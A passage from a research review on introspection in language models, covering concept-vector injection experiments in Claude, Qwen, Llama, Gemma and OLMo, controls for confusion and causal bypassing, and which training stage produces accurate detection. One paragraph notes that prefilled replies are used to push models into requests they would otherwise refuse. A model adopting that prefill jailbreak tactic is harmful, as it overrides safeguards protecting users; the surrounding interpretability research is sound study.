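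Lindsey left out two variants, so the comparison by variant is incomplete. The helpful-only variant of Opus 4 would have been especially informative, because the main test showed the clearest advantage of production training in that model.

Another experiment used prefilled replies, in which someone other than the model writes part of the model's answer. Lindsey again asked which word came to mind when the model read a sentence, but he replaced the answer with a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude models usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected a "bread" vector into the activations for the earlier sentence, the models were more likely to accept the word as their own. In one example, the model made up a reason for having thought of bread, then called its own explanation strange and withdrew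 it.

Two controls support the idea that the model consults its earlier activations. The first injected an unrelated concept to test whether any disturbance would produce the effect, and Lindsey used this as the baseline where it was the stricter one. The second injected "bread" after the prefilled word, during the question about intention, and did not have a similar effect. The concept therefore had to be present before the word appeared, as a real intention would be.

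The result of this experiment depends on what the model says about itself, because it must either disown the prefilled word or accept it. However, Lindsey measures the change that an injection causes within each model, so a constant tendency to apologise largely cancels out. It doesn't cancel out completely, because a model that rarely disowns a prefilled word leaves little room for an injection to reduce its apologies.

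Post-training could easily affect that starting point. People use prefilled replies to get models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, and Anthropic trains Claude to resist this tactic. A variant trained to avoid refusals might have had less of this training. Lindsey suggests that, because of this tactic, checking a reply against earlier intentions would be particularly useful to a post-trained model. He reports the largest effects in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and smaller ones in many other models, but he gives no separate result for the helpful-only variants in the text. Each model's score is the largest reduction at any layer and strength, so the problem of picking the best setting applies here too.

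In Opus 4.1, the effect was also strongest at a different layer, slightly more than halfway through the network. The layer that had worked best for detecting injections, two thirds of the way through, was ineffective. Lindsey concludes that models use separate mechanisms for different introspective tasks. Post-training could therefore improve one of these abilities without changing another.

The remaining experiment tested whether models can control their activations, and it involved no self-report. Lindsey told the model to write a given sentence, and nothing else, while thinking about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". In other trials he told it not to think about the word. As the model wrote, he measured how closely its activations matched the vector for that word.

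All the models represented a word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to think about it, most still represented it more strongly than unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had an effect similar to the direct instruction. Mentioning the word in positive or negative sentences, such as "There is no such thing as aquariums", had a much weaker effect or none.

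A trained denial of having thoughts can't directly lower the score on this test, because the model never describes its thoughts. The basic result appeared in every model, and older models typically showed a larger difference between the two instructions. In the Claude 3 models the word remained active up to the last layer, just before the model outputs its next token, but in newer models such as Opus 4.1 it had faded by then. Lindsey reports no distinct pattern for the helpful-only variants in his text.

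Across the four experiments, the differences that Lindsey attributes to post-training are clearest when a model must say whether it has noticed a thought, and less apparent when it only has to name a word or follow an instruction. We should expect this pattern if post-training mainly affects how models report their states. But the experiments also test different abilities. Lindsey says that controlling activations may not require introspective awareness, so success at that task doesn't show that a model can detect injections but is unwilling to report them.

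### Later Claude models

Anthropic does not appear to have repeated the comparison between production, helpful-only and base versions in its 2026 papers or in the system cards it publishes with new models. The closest work is its July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses a version of the injection test, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model released after Lindsey ran his experiments.

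In a test called forced identification, the researchers began Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim to have detected an injected thought, so the test does not measure detection. Without an injection, the model's most likely word was "elephant". When the researchers injected a different concept during the user's message, the model named that concept on most trials.

"Elephant" is also one of the two words that the helpful-only variant of Opus 4 named most often in its false positives. The match may be a coincidence, since the models are different and an elephant is a common example of something people are told not to think about. But it suggests an ordinary explanation for the false positives. Once a model has answered "yes", it has to name something, and without an injection it names a stock example. If so, the helpful-only variant differs from the production model in how readily it says yes, and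 the word it then names is not evidence of an unusual internal state.

The same paper also examines which part of a concept vector makes a concept reportable. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction in the activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to say that word at some point. They then used Lindsey's method to obtain ordinary concept vectors and split each into a combination of up to 16 of these word directions and a remainder.

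The word-related part typically accounted for only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance, but when the researchers injected it alone, at the best strength, Sonnet 4.5 named the concept nearly as often as when they injected the pure word directions. Injecting the remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength. This matters for Lindsey's comparison because he takes his vectors from the model under test. If post-training changes how much of a vector lies in the word directions, one variant may name concepts better than another for reasons unrelated to noticing an injection.

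Some evidence suggests that post-training changes representations of this kind, not just the wording of the model's answers. In a comparison of a post-trained Claude model with its base model, the post-trained model represented the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, while it was still processing the user's message. When researchers prefilled a reply that went against the model's preferences, a representation of the word "but" became active. These results do not establish whether post-training also made the model better at detecting an injected thought. Testing that would require measuring detections and false positives in both versions.

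## Repeating the injection test on released open models

Only Anthropic can alter Claude's activations, so other researchers have repeated Lindsey's injection test on open models, which anyone can download and modify. They mostly used chat models as the developers released them. Their experiments show whether the result is unique to Claude and include controls that Lindsey did not run.

### Two large models and 821 concepts

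Lederman and Mahowald published a large replication in March 2026 and revised it in April. They added 771 common nouns to Lindsey's 50 words and injected every concept into Qwen3-235B at 15 layers and five strengths. They report using eight layers and four strengths for Llama 3.1 405B, for a total of about 88,000 injection trials across the two models. The rates below are averages over the strengths.

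| Measure | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at the best layer | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Detection rate at the worst layer | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
| Detection with identification at the best layer | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| False positives | 0 of 30 control trials | 0 of 50 control trials |

The basic result therefore also holds outside Claude. With no false positives in thirty control trials, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 10%, but that is far below Qwen's best detection rate.

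The identification rates look fairly close to the 20% that Lindsey found in Claude Opus 4.1, but the two studies count differently. Lindsey treats a garbled reply as a failure, whereas Lederman and Mahowald exclude garbled replies from the calculation. If 1,000 injections produced 300 coherent replies and 150 of those said yes, the detection rate would be 50% by Lederman and Mahowald's method and 15% by Lindsey's. They also told the grading model to be "VERY lenient" about names, so "weather" would count as a correct answer for "lightning". On the other hand, they averaged over injection strengths, while Lindsey reported results at each model's best strength. The peak of 53.9% is also uncertain, because a later experiment in their paper found an ordinary detection rate of 19.0–36.6% for Qwen between layers 20 and 80.

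*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a 2026 blog post, reports another attempt on that model, with no successes by Lindsey's strict criterion in 400 injection trials and no false positives in 80 control trials. But limited resources restricted the test to two concepts, love and capital letters, and a compressed version of the model. The injections were also made at layer 84 of 126, with further checks at layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results from Llama at layer 30, and at layer 80 it named the right concept on only 0.7% of trials. At that rate, we would expect about three successes in 400 trials, and none about 6% of the time. The null result is therefore little evidence about what Llama can do at earlier layers.

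### Noticing an injection and naming it

Both models detected injections far more often than they could identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that a model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. On this view, when a model reports an injection and has to name the concept, it gives a default word.

The most common wrong guess in both models was "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 4 also often named apples when it claimed to notice a thought but none had been injected. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Qwen has a general tendency to say "apple", and gives that answer with a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Llama almost never does,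 so its "apple" guesses remain unexplained.

Lederman and Mahowald reason that if the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses would be related to the injected concept. But the paper's lenient grading counts a related word as correct, so the wrong guesses are unrelated almost by definition. The low identification rates are stronger evidence against partial access, since they are low even with related words counted as correct.

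A more direct test is to stop the injection before the model answers, so the vector no longer pushes the model towards the injected word as it writes. In one experiment with Qwen, Lederman and Mahowald ended the injection at the last token of the user's message. The model could still use the altered activations stored for the prompt.

Detection barely changed, with no significant difference at four layers and small differences elsewhere. But Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at layers 50 to 90. Whether the model says "yes" seems to depend on what happened while it was reading the prompt, and whether it names the concept depends largely on continued injection.

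At layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Its "yes" answers are therefore least trustworthy at these layers, which include the ones where it best distinguished an injection into itself from one into another model. However, the rate had little room to fall in the early layers, since Qwen named the right concept on only about 6% of trials at layer 35 to begin with.

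The timing of the answers fits the same account. Qwen often answered whether it detected an injection with the first token of its reply. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words in, while correct ones came after about 15 words with an injection at layer 20 and about 43 with one at layer 35. Qwen seems to answer yes, then default to "apple" unless the continuing injection eventually pushes it to the right word.

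In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's initial "Ok." with the concept itself, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's identification rate by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. The larger effect on identification is unsurprising because the transcript now contained the answer. In control trials without an injection, neither model claimed to detect a thought, even though the transcript showed it saying an unexplained word such as "Bread."

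*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found a similar division between detection and identification in Gemma 3 27B. The model detected injections best at middle layers, but when the researchers wrote the "yes" for it (forced identification), its identification kept improving towards the late layers.

### Seven versions of the prompt

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tried seven prompts on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, with the same injections for each prompt, to check whether the result depended on the wording.

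| Prompt | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Mentions injections on half of the trials and asks whether the model detects one | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Alternative | Invites the model to discuss any concept it likes if it detects nothing | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Skeptical | Falsely puts the injection rate at 20% and tells the model to be conservative | Moderate detection, no false positives |
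| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalises naming any concept | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Structured | Demands a rigid format, such as "Detection: Yes" | Much less detection in Gemma but not in Qwen |
| Unprompted | Asks whether the model notices anything unusual, without mentioning injections | Less detection and more false positives in both |
| Hints | Describes injections as strong associations, "on the tip of your tongue" | Less detection and more false positives in both |

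The first four prompts differ considerably in what they encourage, so the effect does not depend on one exact phrase. But it is fragile, since the hints that were meant to help made both models less accurate. Claude also had trouble with the unprompted question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 a similar one, it wrongly answered yes on 20% of control trials.

Gemma appeared much worse at detecting injections only because the structured prompt made it answer in a fixed format. The same problem could affect comparisons between variants that differ in how well they follow instructions, as some of Lindsey's variants did.

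### Does an injection simply push answers towards "yes"?

Lindsey checked that his injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions. Victor Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, argued that counting answers is too crude a check. He added a vector to Mistral Small, a model with 22 billion parameters, and asked it either "Do you detect an injected thought?" or "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" He then measured the logit difference, which is the gap between the scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no". If d is that gap and no other answer is possible, then

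probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Without an injection, d was negative for both questions and the model always said no. As the injection became stronger, d rose similarly for both. Godet found the same pattern in smaller Qwen and Llama models.

A made-up example shows why the answers alone could hide this. Suppose d starts at −3 for the question about injected thoughts and at −9 for the one about arithmetic, so the probabilities of "yes" are about 5% and 0.01%. If an injection adds 4 to both gaps, the probabilities become 73% and 0.7%. The model now usually claims to detect a thought but still almost never says that 1+1=3, even though the injection raised d by the same amount for both questions.

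Godet attributes the effect to confusion. An injection disturbs the network and makes its answers less certain, so a model that was certain to answer "no" becomes more likely to answer "yes". He says that his experiments have no bearing on larger models. His prompt did not explain what an injection was, so his test was harder than Lindsey's.

*Introspection or entropy?*, a post that was online by June 2026, extends the argument to 14 open models from five families. For each model, the post measures how much further an injection moved the answer to the detection question towards "yes" than it moved the answers to factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" The difference averaged almost exactly zero across the models, but it was large in some of them, in both directions. The detection answer moved 4.14 units further than the factual ones in Qwen-1.7B and 2.83 units less in Qwen-32B.

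If injections only make models less certain, they should also push a confident "yes" towards "no". The post tests this by reversing the questions. It asks "Was this a control trial (no injection)?", for which the right answer after an injection is "no", and compares this with factual questions such as "Is the Earth round?" Qwen-235B moved towards "no" on both, so its apparently correct answer to the first may only have reflected uncertainty. However, injections made Qwen-14B more inclined to say that there had been no injection. The clearest pattern across questions was that injections moved the logit difference back towards zero, and moved it more when it had started further away.

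Lederman and Mahowald's data only partly fit this account. Without an injection, Qwen3-235B wrongly answered "yes" to two of their 20 ordinary questions, and injections cut its "yes" answers to about half on both, which looks like growing uncertainty. But on 17 of the 18 questions it had answered "no", it said "yes" on fewer than 3% of injection trials. The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", at 22.7%, which may again be due to the apples. Injections also mostly lowered the ratio of "yes" to "no" inside the network on these questions, whereas the confusion account predicts a rise.

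A bias confined to questions about injections is harder to rule out. Lederman and Mahowald asked their models whether *another* model had received an injection. At some layers, the models answered "yes" less often than when asked about themselves, and in the first version of their paper Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence of direct access to internal states. They later noticed that the question about the other model used a much longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, it answered "yes" about as rarely. When they asked it about another model in a short prompt, it answered "yes" much more often, though in many cases still less often than about itself. They withdrew their claim of direct access but maintain that detection at the best layers exceeds all of their controls.

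### Tests that rule out a bias towards "yes"

In his follow-up, described in a comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, Godet avoids yes-or-no questions by injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which sentence it was. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and a tendency to say yes doesn't raise the score. Models did better than chance, and larger models were more accurate.

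Godet had not expected small models to manage this, and the result made him less sceptical. He suggests that Lindsey's test is harder because a model must be willing to report an injection as well as able to detect it. That would support the masking explanation, or a strict reporting threshold. But the task presupposes an injection, so it can't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm. A model might also succeed by picking whichever sentence stands out, without representing that its own activations had been changed.

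*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests a different version of the objection, that some concept vectors happen to contain a component that promotes "yes". The researchers divided 500 concepts into 242 that Gemma detected fairly often and 258 that it mostly missed. They calculated the direction between the two groups' average vectors, and split each concept's vector into a component along that direction and a remainder. Then they swapped each part separately with the matching part of a concept vector from the other group.

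| Vector injected | Detection rate, usually detected concepts | Detection rate, usually missed concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Component along the direction swapped | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Remainder swapped | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Swapping the component along the direction and swapping the remainder had effects of similar size, so the remainder matters about as much as the direction. If the direction alone were responsible, swapping the component along it would have reversed the results completely, and swapping the remainder would have had no effect.

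The researchers also took pairs of concepts, subtracted one vector from the other, and separately injected the difference and its opposite. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, the model could detect at most one of the two. It detected both in 23.3% of pairs of usually detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of usually missed ones.

These results are strong evidence against a single "yes" direction. They are much weaker evidence against Godet's confusion account, in which a disturbance in any direction weakens a confident "no", so opposite vectors can both produce a "yes". Better evidence against confusion is that Gemma detects some concepts almost always and others never. The researchers found that the length of the vectors does not explain this difference, but some directions may still disturb the network more than others when the vectors are equally long.

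### Causal bypassing

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe a more general problem. To show that a report depends on an internal state, an experimenter changes the state and checks whether the report changes with it. The experimenter hopes that the intervention changes the report by changing the state. But the intervention may instead change the report by another route, in which case the report will be accurate even though the state played no part in producing it.

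Naming the injected concept is very vulnerable to bypassing, in which the injection produces the report without going through the model's altered state, because a bread vector pushes the model directly towards the word "bread". Detecting an injection is less vulnerable, because a vector for bread or capital letters is unrelated to the idea of receiving an injection. Morris and Plunkett saw no way for such a vector to produce the report "I detect an injected thought" except through the altered state, and they called Lindsey's experiment the only one they knew of that effectively ruled out bypassing.

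They later added a note conceding that detection might have the same problem. A commenter had worried that a bread vector might lead a model to claim to detect a thought only because that lets it talk about bread.

Several results count against this version of bypassing. Detection persisted in Gemma and Qwen when the alternative prompt let them talk about bread after a "no", as it did in Lindsey's test of this idea on Opus 4.1. It also persisted when the anti-reward prompt penalised them for mentioning bread at all. Finally, Qwen usually said yes and talked about apples, whereas a model that says yes in order to talk about bread should then talk about bread.

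*Introspection or entropy?* also reports a test that injected one concept, such as masquerades, and asked the model whether it detected a thought about a different one, such as oceans. Saying yes to this question would not give the model an opening to mention masquerades. None of the 14 models moved significantly further towards "yes" when the question named the injected concept than when it named a different one. The post's author takes this as evidence against introspection. It is good evidence that the answer does not depend on the concept, but content-agnostic detection also predicts this result.

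Pearson-Vogel and colleagues stop injecting before they ask their question. A researcher from their project objected that the injection in the post's test continued throughout the answer. That adds noise to the scores, and it means correctly naming what was injected can't count as introspection.

Confusion is also a form of bypassing, which the original argument for detection overlooks. If disturbing the network is enough to produce a "yes", a bread vector can produce one without any connection to the idea of an injection. The argument that detection resists bypassing therefore depends on how well the experiments control for general disturbance.

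### Injected thoughts and strange prompts

A model that detects something unusual may not be detecting that its activations were altered. Lindsey's test can't distinguish the two, because something is unusual on exactly the trials where the activations were altered. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated them by adding trials on which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept.

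Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B passed the ordinary test, with a fair number of detections and very few false positives. But they frequently reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. Singh and colleagues then let the models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen strongly favored "neither". Gemma 3 27B largely passed the ordinary test but also failed the three-way test.

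The failures with three options are more informative than those with two, because a model that has just read that it is obsessed with bread could reasonably report an injected thought when the only other choice is no injected thought. Singh and colleagues argue that passing the ordinary test requires only a general sensitivity to irregularity. They do not conclude that these models can't introspect, and they accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them.

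That sensitivity can't be completely general, at least in the larger models, because Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B raised no false alarms when their transcript contained an unexplained "Bread." That is a much milder oddity than an announced obsession, though, and nobody appears to have given these two models the three options. Nobody outside Anthropic could give Claude those options with an injection.

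### Why model families can't isolate post-training

Qwen3-235B detected more injections than Llama 3.1 405B, but Alibaba's post-training may not be the reason, because the two models also differ in size, architecture and pretraining data. Llama needed stronger injections than Qwen, and its replies became garbled at different layers. Lederman and Mahowald leave garbled replies out of the detection rates, so they also exclude different kinds of trial for each model.

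Comparing models from one company does not isolate the effect of post-training. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, whereas the newer and smaller Qwen3-32B passed the ordinary test. Size alone can't explain the difference, but either pretraining or post-training could, because Alibaba changed both between the two generations.

The same difficulty undermines the conclusion of *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*. Its author suspects, with low confidence, that Claude's introspective awareness comes from Anthropic's post-training, perhaps from the character that it gives the assistant. But Claude and Llama differ in too many ways for Claude's success and Llama's failure to show this. A commenter on the post adds that *Introspection or entropy?* can't settle the question about Anthropic's post-training either, because its 14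 models do not include Claude.

Researchers need models that share a base model to isolate the effect of post-training, and copies saved before and after each stage to find out which part of post-training matters. Lederman and Mahowald did not test the base versions of their two models or any intermediate copies. Their results therefore establish that some finished chat models can detect injections, but not at which stage of training that ability arose.

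## Which stage of training produces accurate detection

The Allen Institute publishes checkpoints, copies of its models from successive stages of training, so outsiders can test a model before and after each stage. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* applies Lindsey's injection test to four checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model: the base model and those saved after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. It then retrains some of these checkpoints to find out which aspect of the training mattered.

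### Detection at each stage

The OLMo base model and the SFT checkpoint both often reported a thought when none had been injected, and neither could distinguish injection trials from control trials. The DPO checkpoint was the first with a false-positive rate close to zero, and it still detected a moderate share of injections. With injections at layer 25 and strength 4, the net score was −11.5 points after SFT and +9.8 after DPO. These scores count every detection, whether or not the model names the right concept.

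The failure of SFT is a little surprising. Šekrst found that the phrase "as an AI language model" is common in the SFT examples for OLMo 2. If the examples for OLMo 3.1 are similar, we might expect SFT to teach the model to deny having injected thoughts, but the model still claimed to have them after SFT.

Google has released only the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 27B. The base version reported noticing a thought about equally often with and without an injection, whereas the chat version had a net score of +38.2 at strength 4. Claude's base models failed similarly. Because the two Gemma versions differ by all of Google's post-training, only OLMo can show which stage matters.

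### How DPO differs from SFT

SFT minimises −log π(y_w | x), where x is the prompt, y_w is a good response and π is the probability that the model gives to that response. The only way to reduce this loss is to make the good response more likely. DPO also uses a rejected response, y_l, and minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ (log π(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)) − (log π(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)) ] ).

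- π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives to a response. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO.
- log π(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x) is how much more likely the preferred response has become since the start of training, on a logarithmic scale.
- log π(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x) is the same quantity for the rejected response.
- The difference between these two quantities is the margin. It starts at zero and grows as the preferred response gains on the rejected one.
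- β scales the margin. The researchers mostly used 0.1.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the scaled margin into a number between 0 and 1, and −log turns that number into a loss that approaches zero as the margin grows.

Suppose that training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 15. The margin is 20, the scaled margin is 2 and σ(2) is 0.88, so the loss is 0.13, compared with 0.69 at the start. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the preferred response fell by 5 and that of the rejected response fell by 25. DPO can therefore work largely by making rejected responses less likely.

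### Nine ways of retraining OLMo

The researchers drew 5,000 random pairs from the Allen Institute's public DPO data and trained for one pass over them. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Eight of the nine runs started from the SFT checkpoint and one from the base model.

Some runs include a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving its predictions away from those of the reference model.

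| Training | Net score (points) | Detection with identification |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 ± 1.6 | 7.0% |
| A different contrastive loss, with a KL penalty | +14.3 ± 1.6 | 6.8% |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 ± 2.1 | 5.8% |
| DPO on the base model | +8.4 ± 1.4 | 2.4% |
| DPO with shuffled labels | +0.6 ± 2.8 | 3.6% |
| SFT on the preferred responses | −13.5 ± 3.6 | 4.6% |
| SFT on the preferred responses, with a KL penalty | −15.6 ± 3.6 | 4.8% |
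| SFT on the rejected responses | −16.2 ± 3.6 | 4.6% |
| DPO with reversed labels | −21.8 ± 3.2 | 1.0% |

SFT on the preferred responses, the same good examples DPO used, left the score about where it had started, so exposure to those examples is not enough. Adding a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point did not help, so drift does not explain SFT's failure. DPO worked almost as well without a reference model, so the comparison with the starting copy is not essential. Neither is DPO's exact formula, since a different loss that also contrasts preferred and rejected responses did as well.

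The run on the base model shows that a model can skip the SFT stage. Assistant-like text may still be necessary, because the base model was also trained on such text: the Allen Institute includes instructions and worked reasoning in the later part of pretraining.

In the run with shuffled labels, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs. The model was trained on the same text with the same loss but had no consistent preference to learn, and its final score was near zero. When every label was reversed, the score fell well below the starting point. So the model has to learn to favour the better response, not just train on pairs of responses.

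However, the run with shuffled labels scored about 12 points higher than the SFT checkpoint. This training may have raised the score only by making the model say "yes" less often, since a model that never says "yes" scores zero. If so, almost half of the 26-point gain from standard DPO might not come from learning the preferences.

The last column of the table also suggests that false positives account for much of the difference. After SFT on the preferred responses, the model reported an injection and named the right concept on 4.6% of trials, compared with 3.5% for the Allen Institute's own DPO checkpoint. A model that readily answers "yes" will sometimes name the concept because the injection makes the word more likely, so these successes are weak evidence of detection when false positives are common.

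The result also depends on β. Standard DPO scored +5.8 with a β of 0.01 and −0.3 with a β of 0.5. A larger β brings the loss close to zero at a smaller margin, so training pushes the model less far from its starting point.

### No single kind of data is responsible

The preference pairs cover eight domains: safety, language-processing tasks, instruction following, general requests, code, mathematics, science and multilingual text. The researchers repeated the DPO run without each domain in turn, and then with each domain alone. Every score was positive, ranging from +8.3 to +14.2 with one domain left out and from +3.8 to +14.9 with only one domain.

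So no single domain was necessary. Training on safety data alone gave the lowest score, +3.8 ± 2.7, and training on multilingual data alone gave the highest. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned to answer the injection question from examples of refusals or examples about its own nature. Pairs about mathematics or code are very unlikely to teach a model what to say about injected thoughts.

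The model must learn something more general from these pairs. Rejected responses may contain unsupported claims more often, which would teach the model to avoid making them. The researchers did not test this, and they say they have not identified how post-training produces the change.

### How a score can be negative

A detector that doesn't work should score zero, because the model would say "yes" equally often with and without an injection. Lindsey's net scores can fall below zero when a model says "yes" but names the wrong concept. The OLMo scores don't require the right name, so a score of −11.5 means that the grader accepted fewer replies as detections with an injection than without one.

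The grading rules probably contribute to this. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the grading model has to answer "no" if a reply is incoherent, repetitive or off the question. Injections can garble replies, so this rule can lower the detection rate without lowering the false-positive rate on control trials, which have no injection. Suppose a checkpoint says "yes" on half of all trials, with or without an injection, but injections garble 23% of its replies. Its detection rate falls to 38.5% while its false-positive rate stays at 50%, so its score is −11.5. Lederman and Mahowald avoid this particular problem by leaving incoherent replies out of their detection rates.

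Garbling could even hide a working detector. If a checkpoint detected 15% of concepts very well, with a d′ of 3, and the rest not at all, it would score about +11 at a false-positive rate of 1% and +7.5 at a rate of 50%. If injections also garbled a third of the replies, those scores would fall to about +7 and −12. A checkpoint could therefore move from a clearly negative score to a clearly positive one just by answering "yes" less often, without any improvement in its detector.

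This example works only if many replies are garbled, but its uneven detection is realistic. The researchers injected 500 concepts into Gemma's chat version, which detected 55 of them on at least 90% of trials and never detected 63. Counting the garbled replies at each OLMo checkpoint would show how much they affect the results.

A negative score could also come from the confusion that Godet described. The later blog post that extended his argument to 14 open models found that injections tend to move the logit difference between "yes" and "no" towards zero. The table below shows what would happen to three imaginary checkpoints if every injection shrank that difference to 30% of its original size.

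| Checkpoint | "Yes" without an injection | "Yes" with an injection | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "yes" | 70% | 56% | −14 |
| Nearly undecided | 43% | 48% | +5 |
| Confident "no" | 0.2% | 14% | +14 |

None of these checkpoints has a detector, yet their scores resemble those of the retrained OLMo models. If DPO only made OLMo more confident in answering "no", confusion could explain the rest of the result. This is a serious alternative to concluding that DPO taught OLMo to detect injections.

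Confusion is a much weaker explanation for the results of Gemma's chat version. Shrinking the logit difference towards zero can't raise the probability of "yes" above 50%, but Gemma detected "trees" on 97% of trials and "garlic" on all of them. Detection rates above 50% for individual concepts would be similarly good evidence in OLMo, but an average score of 10 to 14 points is weaker evidence.

### DPO does much less for Gemma

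The researchers also applied DPO to Gemma's base version, again with 5,000 pairs from the Allen Institute's data. The base version scored −2.7 before this training. Afterward it scored +4.6 at best, with a β of 0.005, and −4.9 ± 3.3 with the standard β of 0.1. The official chat version scored +38.2, so this training accounts for only a small part of the difference between Google's base and chat versions.

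The researchers suggest that Google used further stages or data that they can't reproduce. The researchers' own DPO run was also small and used pairs from another developer's recipe. A larger run with different pairs might do better, but more DPO doesn't reliably improve detection. The Allen Institute's complete DPO stage gave OLMo a score of only +9.8, less than the researchers got from 5,000 pairs.

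DPO is therefore sufficient to produce some apparent detection in OLMo, and it isn't the whole cause of accurate detection in Gemma.

### Evidence carriers and gates

The researchers looked for the mechanism in Gemma because suitable tools for that model are publicly available. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. To test whether a part mattered, they injected a concept and replaced that part's output with its average output from trials without an injection.

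Replacing the MLP's output at layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only part that substantially raised detection when the researchers copied its output from an injection trial into a trial without an injection. Replacing the attention part of any layer made little difference.

They then used a transcoder, which approximates an MLP as a large collection of features, only a few of which are active at once. This led them to a process with two steps:

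1. An injection at layer 37 activates "evidence carriers", most of them in the layers just after it. A carrier becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in a particular direction. Some respond to a topic, such as geological terms when the concept is granite. Others are more general and usually respond to interjections or informal changes of subject.
2. The carriers suppress "gates" at layers 45 to 61. The gates push the answer towards "no", and they are most active when there is no injection. Once the carriers have suppressed them enough, the model can answer "yes".

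The division into two steps explains how a model can detect injections in opposite directions. A single carrier responds to a vector or its opposite, but not both. A gate that receives signals from many carriers can switch off in both cases. Such a gate is most active when nothing is injected, and its activity falls as the injection gets stronger in either direction, forming an upside-down V on a graph.

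Several interventions support this account. Resetting the 200 strongest gates to their values without an injection removed most detections. Copying their values from injection trials into control trials made the model falsely report an injected thought in up to 25.1% of them. Switching off all the identified carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled its activity. By contrast, the 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "yes" had no measurable effect on detection.

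No small group of carriers is essential, since the researchers had to reset about 441,000 of them to lower the detection rate from 38.6% to 13.8%. The circuit also does not fully explain why the model fails to detect some concepts. The model never detected "monuments", although carriers suppressed the main gate for that concept too. The suppression was apparently too weak.

### The same circuit in the base version

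In Gemma's base version, the upside-down V was much weaker for two gates at layer 45 and absent for one at layer 50. Replacing the outputs of single layers did not meaningfully change the base version's answers. All three gates kept their usual pattern after the researchers removed the refusal direction, so they are not simply part of the mechanism for refusing requests.

One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers used a transcoder trained on the chat version for both versions, so that they could compare the same features. If the base version does the same job with slightly different directions in its activations, this transcoder could miss it. The experiments that replaced whole layers did not use a transcoder, but they can't settle whether it does, because the base version does not distinguish injections from controls and so had no accurate detection to disrupt.

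Measuring the base version at all is still an important strength, because someone who measures only the finished model can mistake an inherited property for an effect of training. For example, *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) found that the base model largely determined how strongly a model's activity was concentrated in a small part of the network, and that a light round of reinforcement learning did not change this concentration.

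They found a larger change in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, but declined to attribute it to the intensity of post-training because they had only one comparison across model families. The same caution applies to Gemma 3, because its gates changed between the base and chat versions, and several kinds of training may lie between the two. It also remains unknown whether DPO produces the gates, since the evidence about training stages comes from OLMo and not from Gemma, where the gates were found.

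### Detection outside the assistant's role

Post-training mostly teaches a model to write as the assistant. The researchers tested whether detection depends on that role by giving Gemma's chat version the same test in six formats, with the same injections each time.

| Format | What the model had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat | The assistant's answer | Highest reliability, no false positives |
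| Plain text with speaker labels | The assistant's answer, without the special chat formatting | Less detection, no false positives |
| Reversed roles | The user's report of an injection | Less detection, no false positives |
| No roles | A continuation without speaker labels | Less detection, no false positives |
| Alice and Bob | The answer of Bob, an AI, to a researcher called Alice | False claims of injected thoughts |
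| Story | A scene in which an AI reports its internal state | False claims of injected thoughts |

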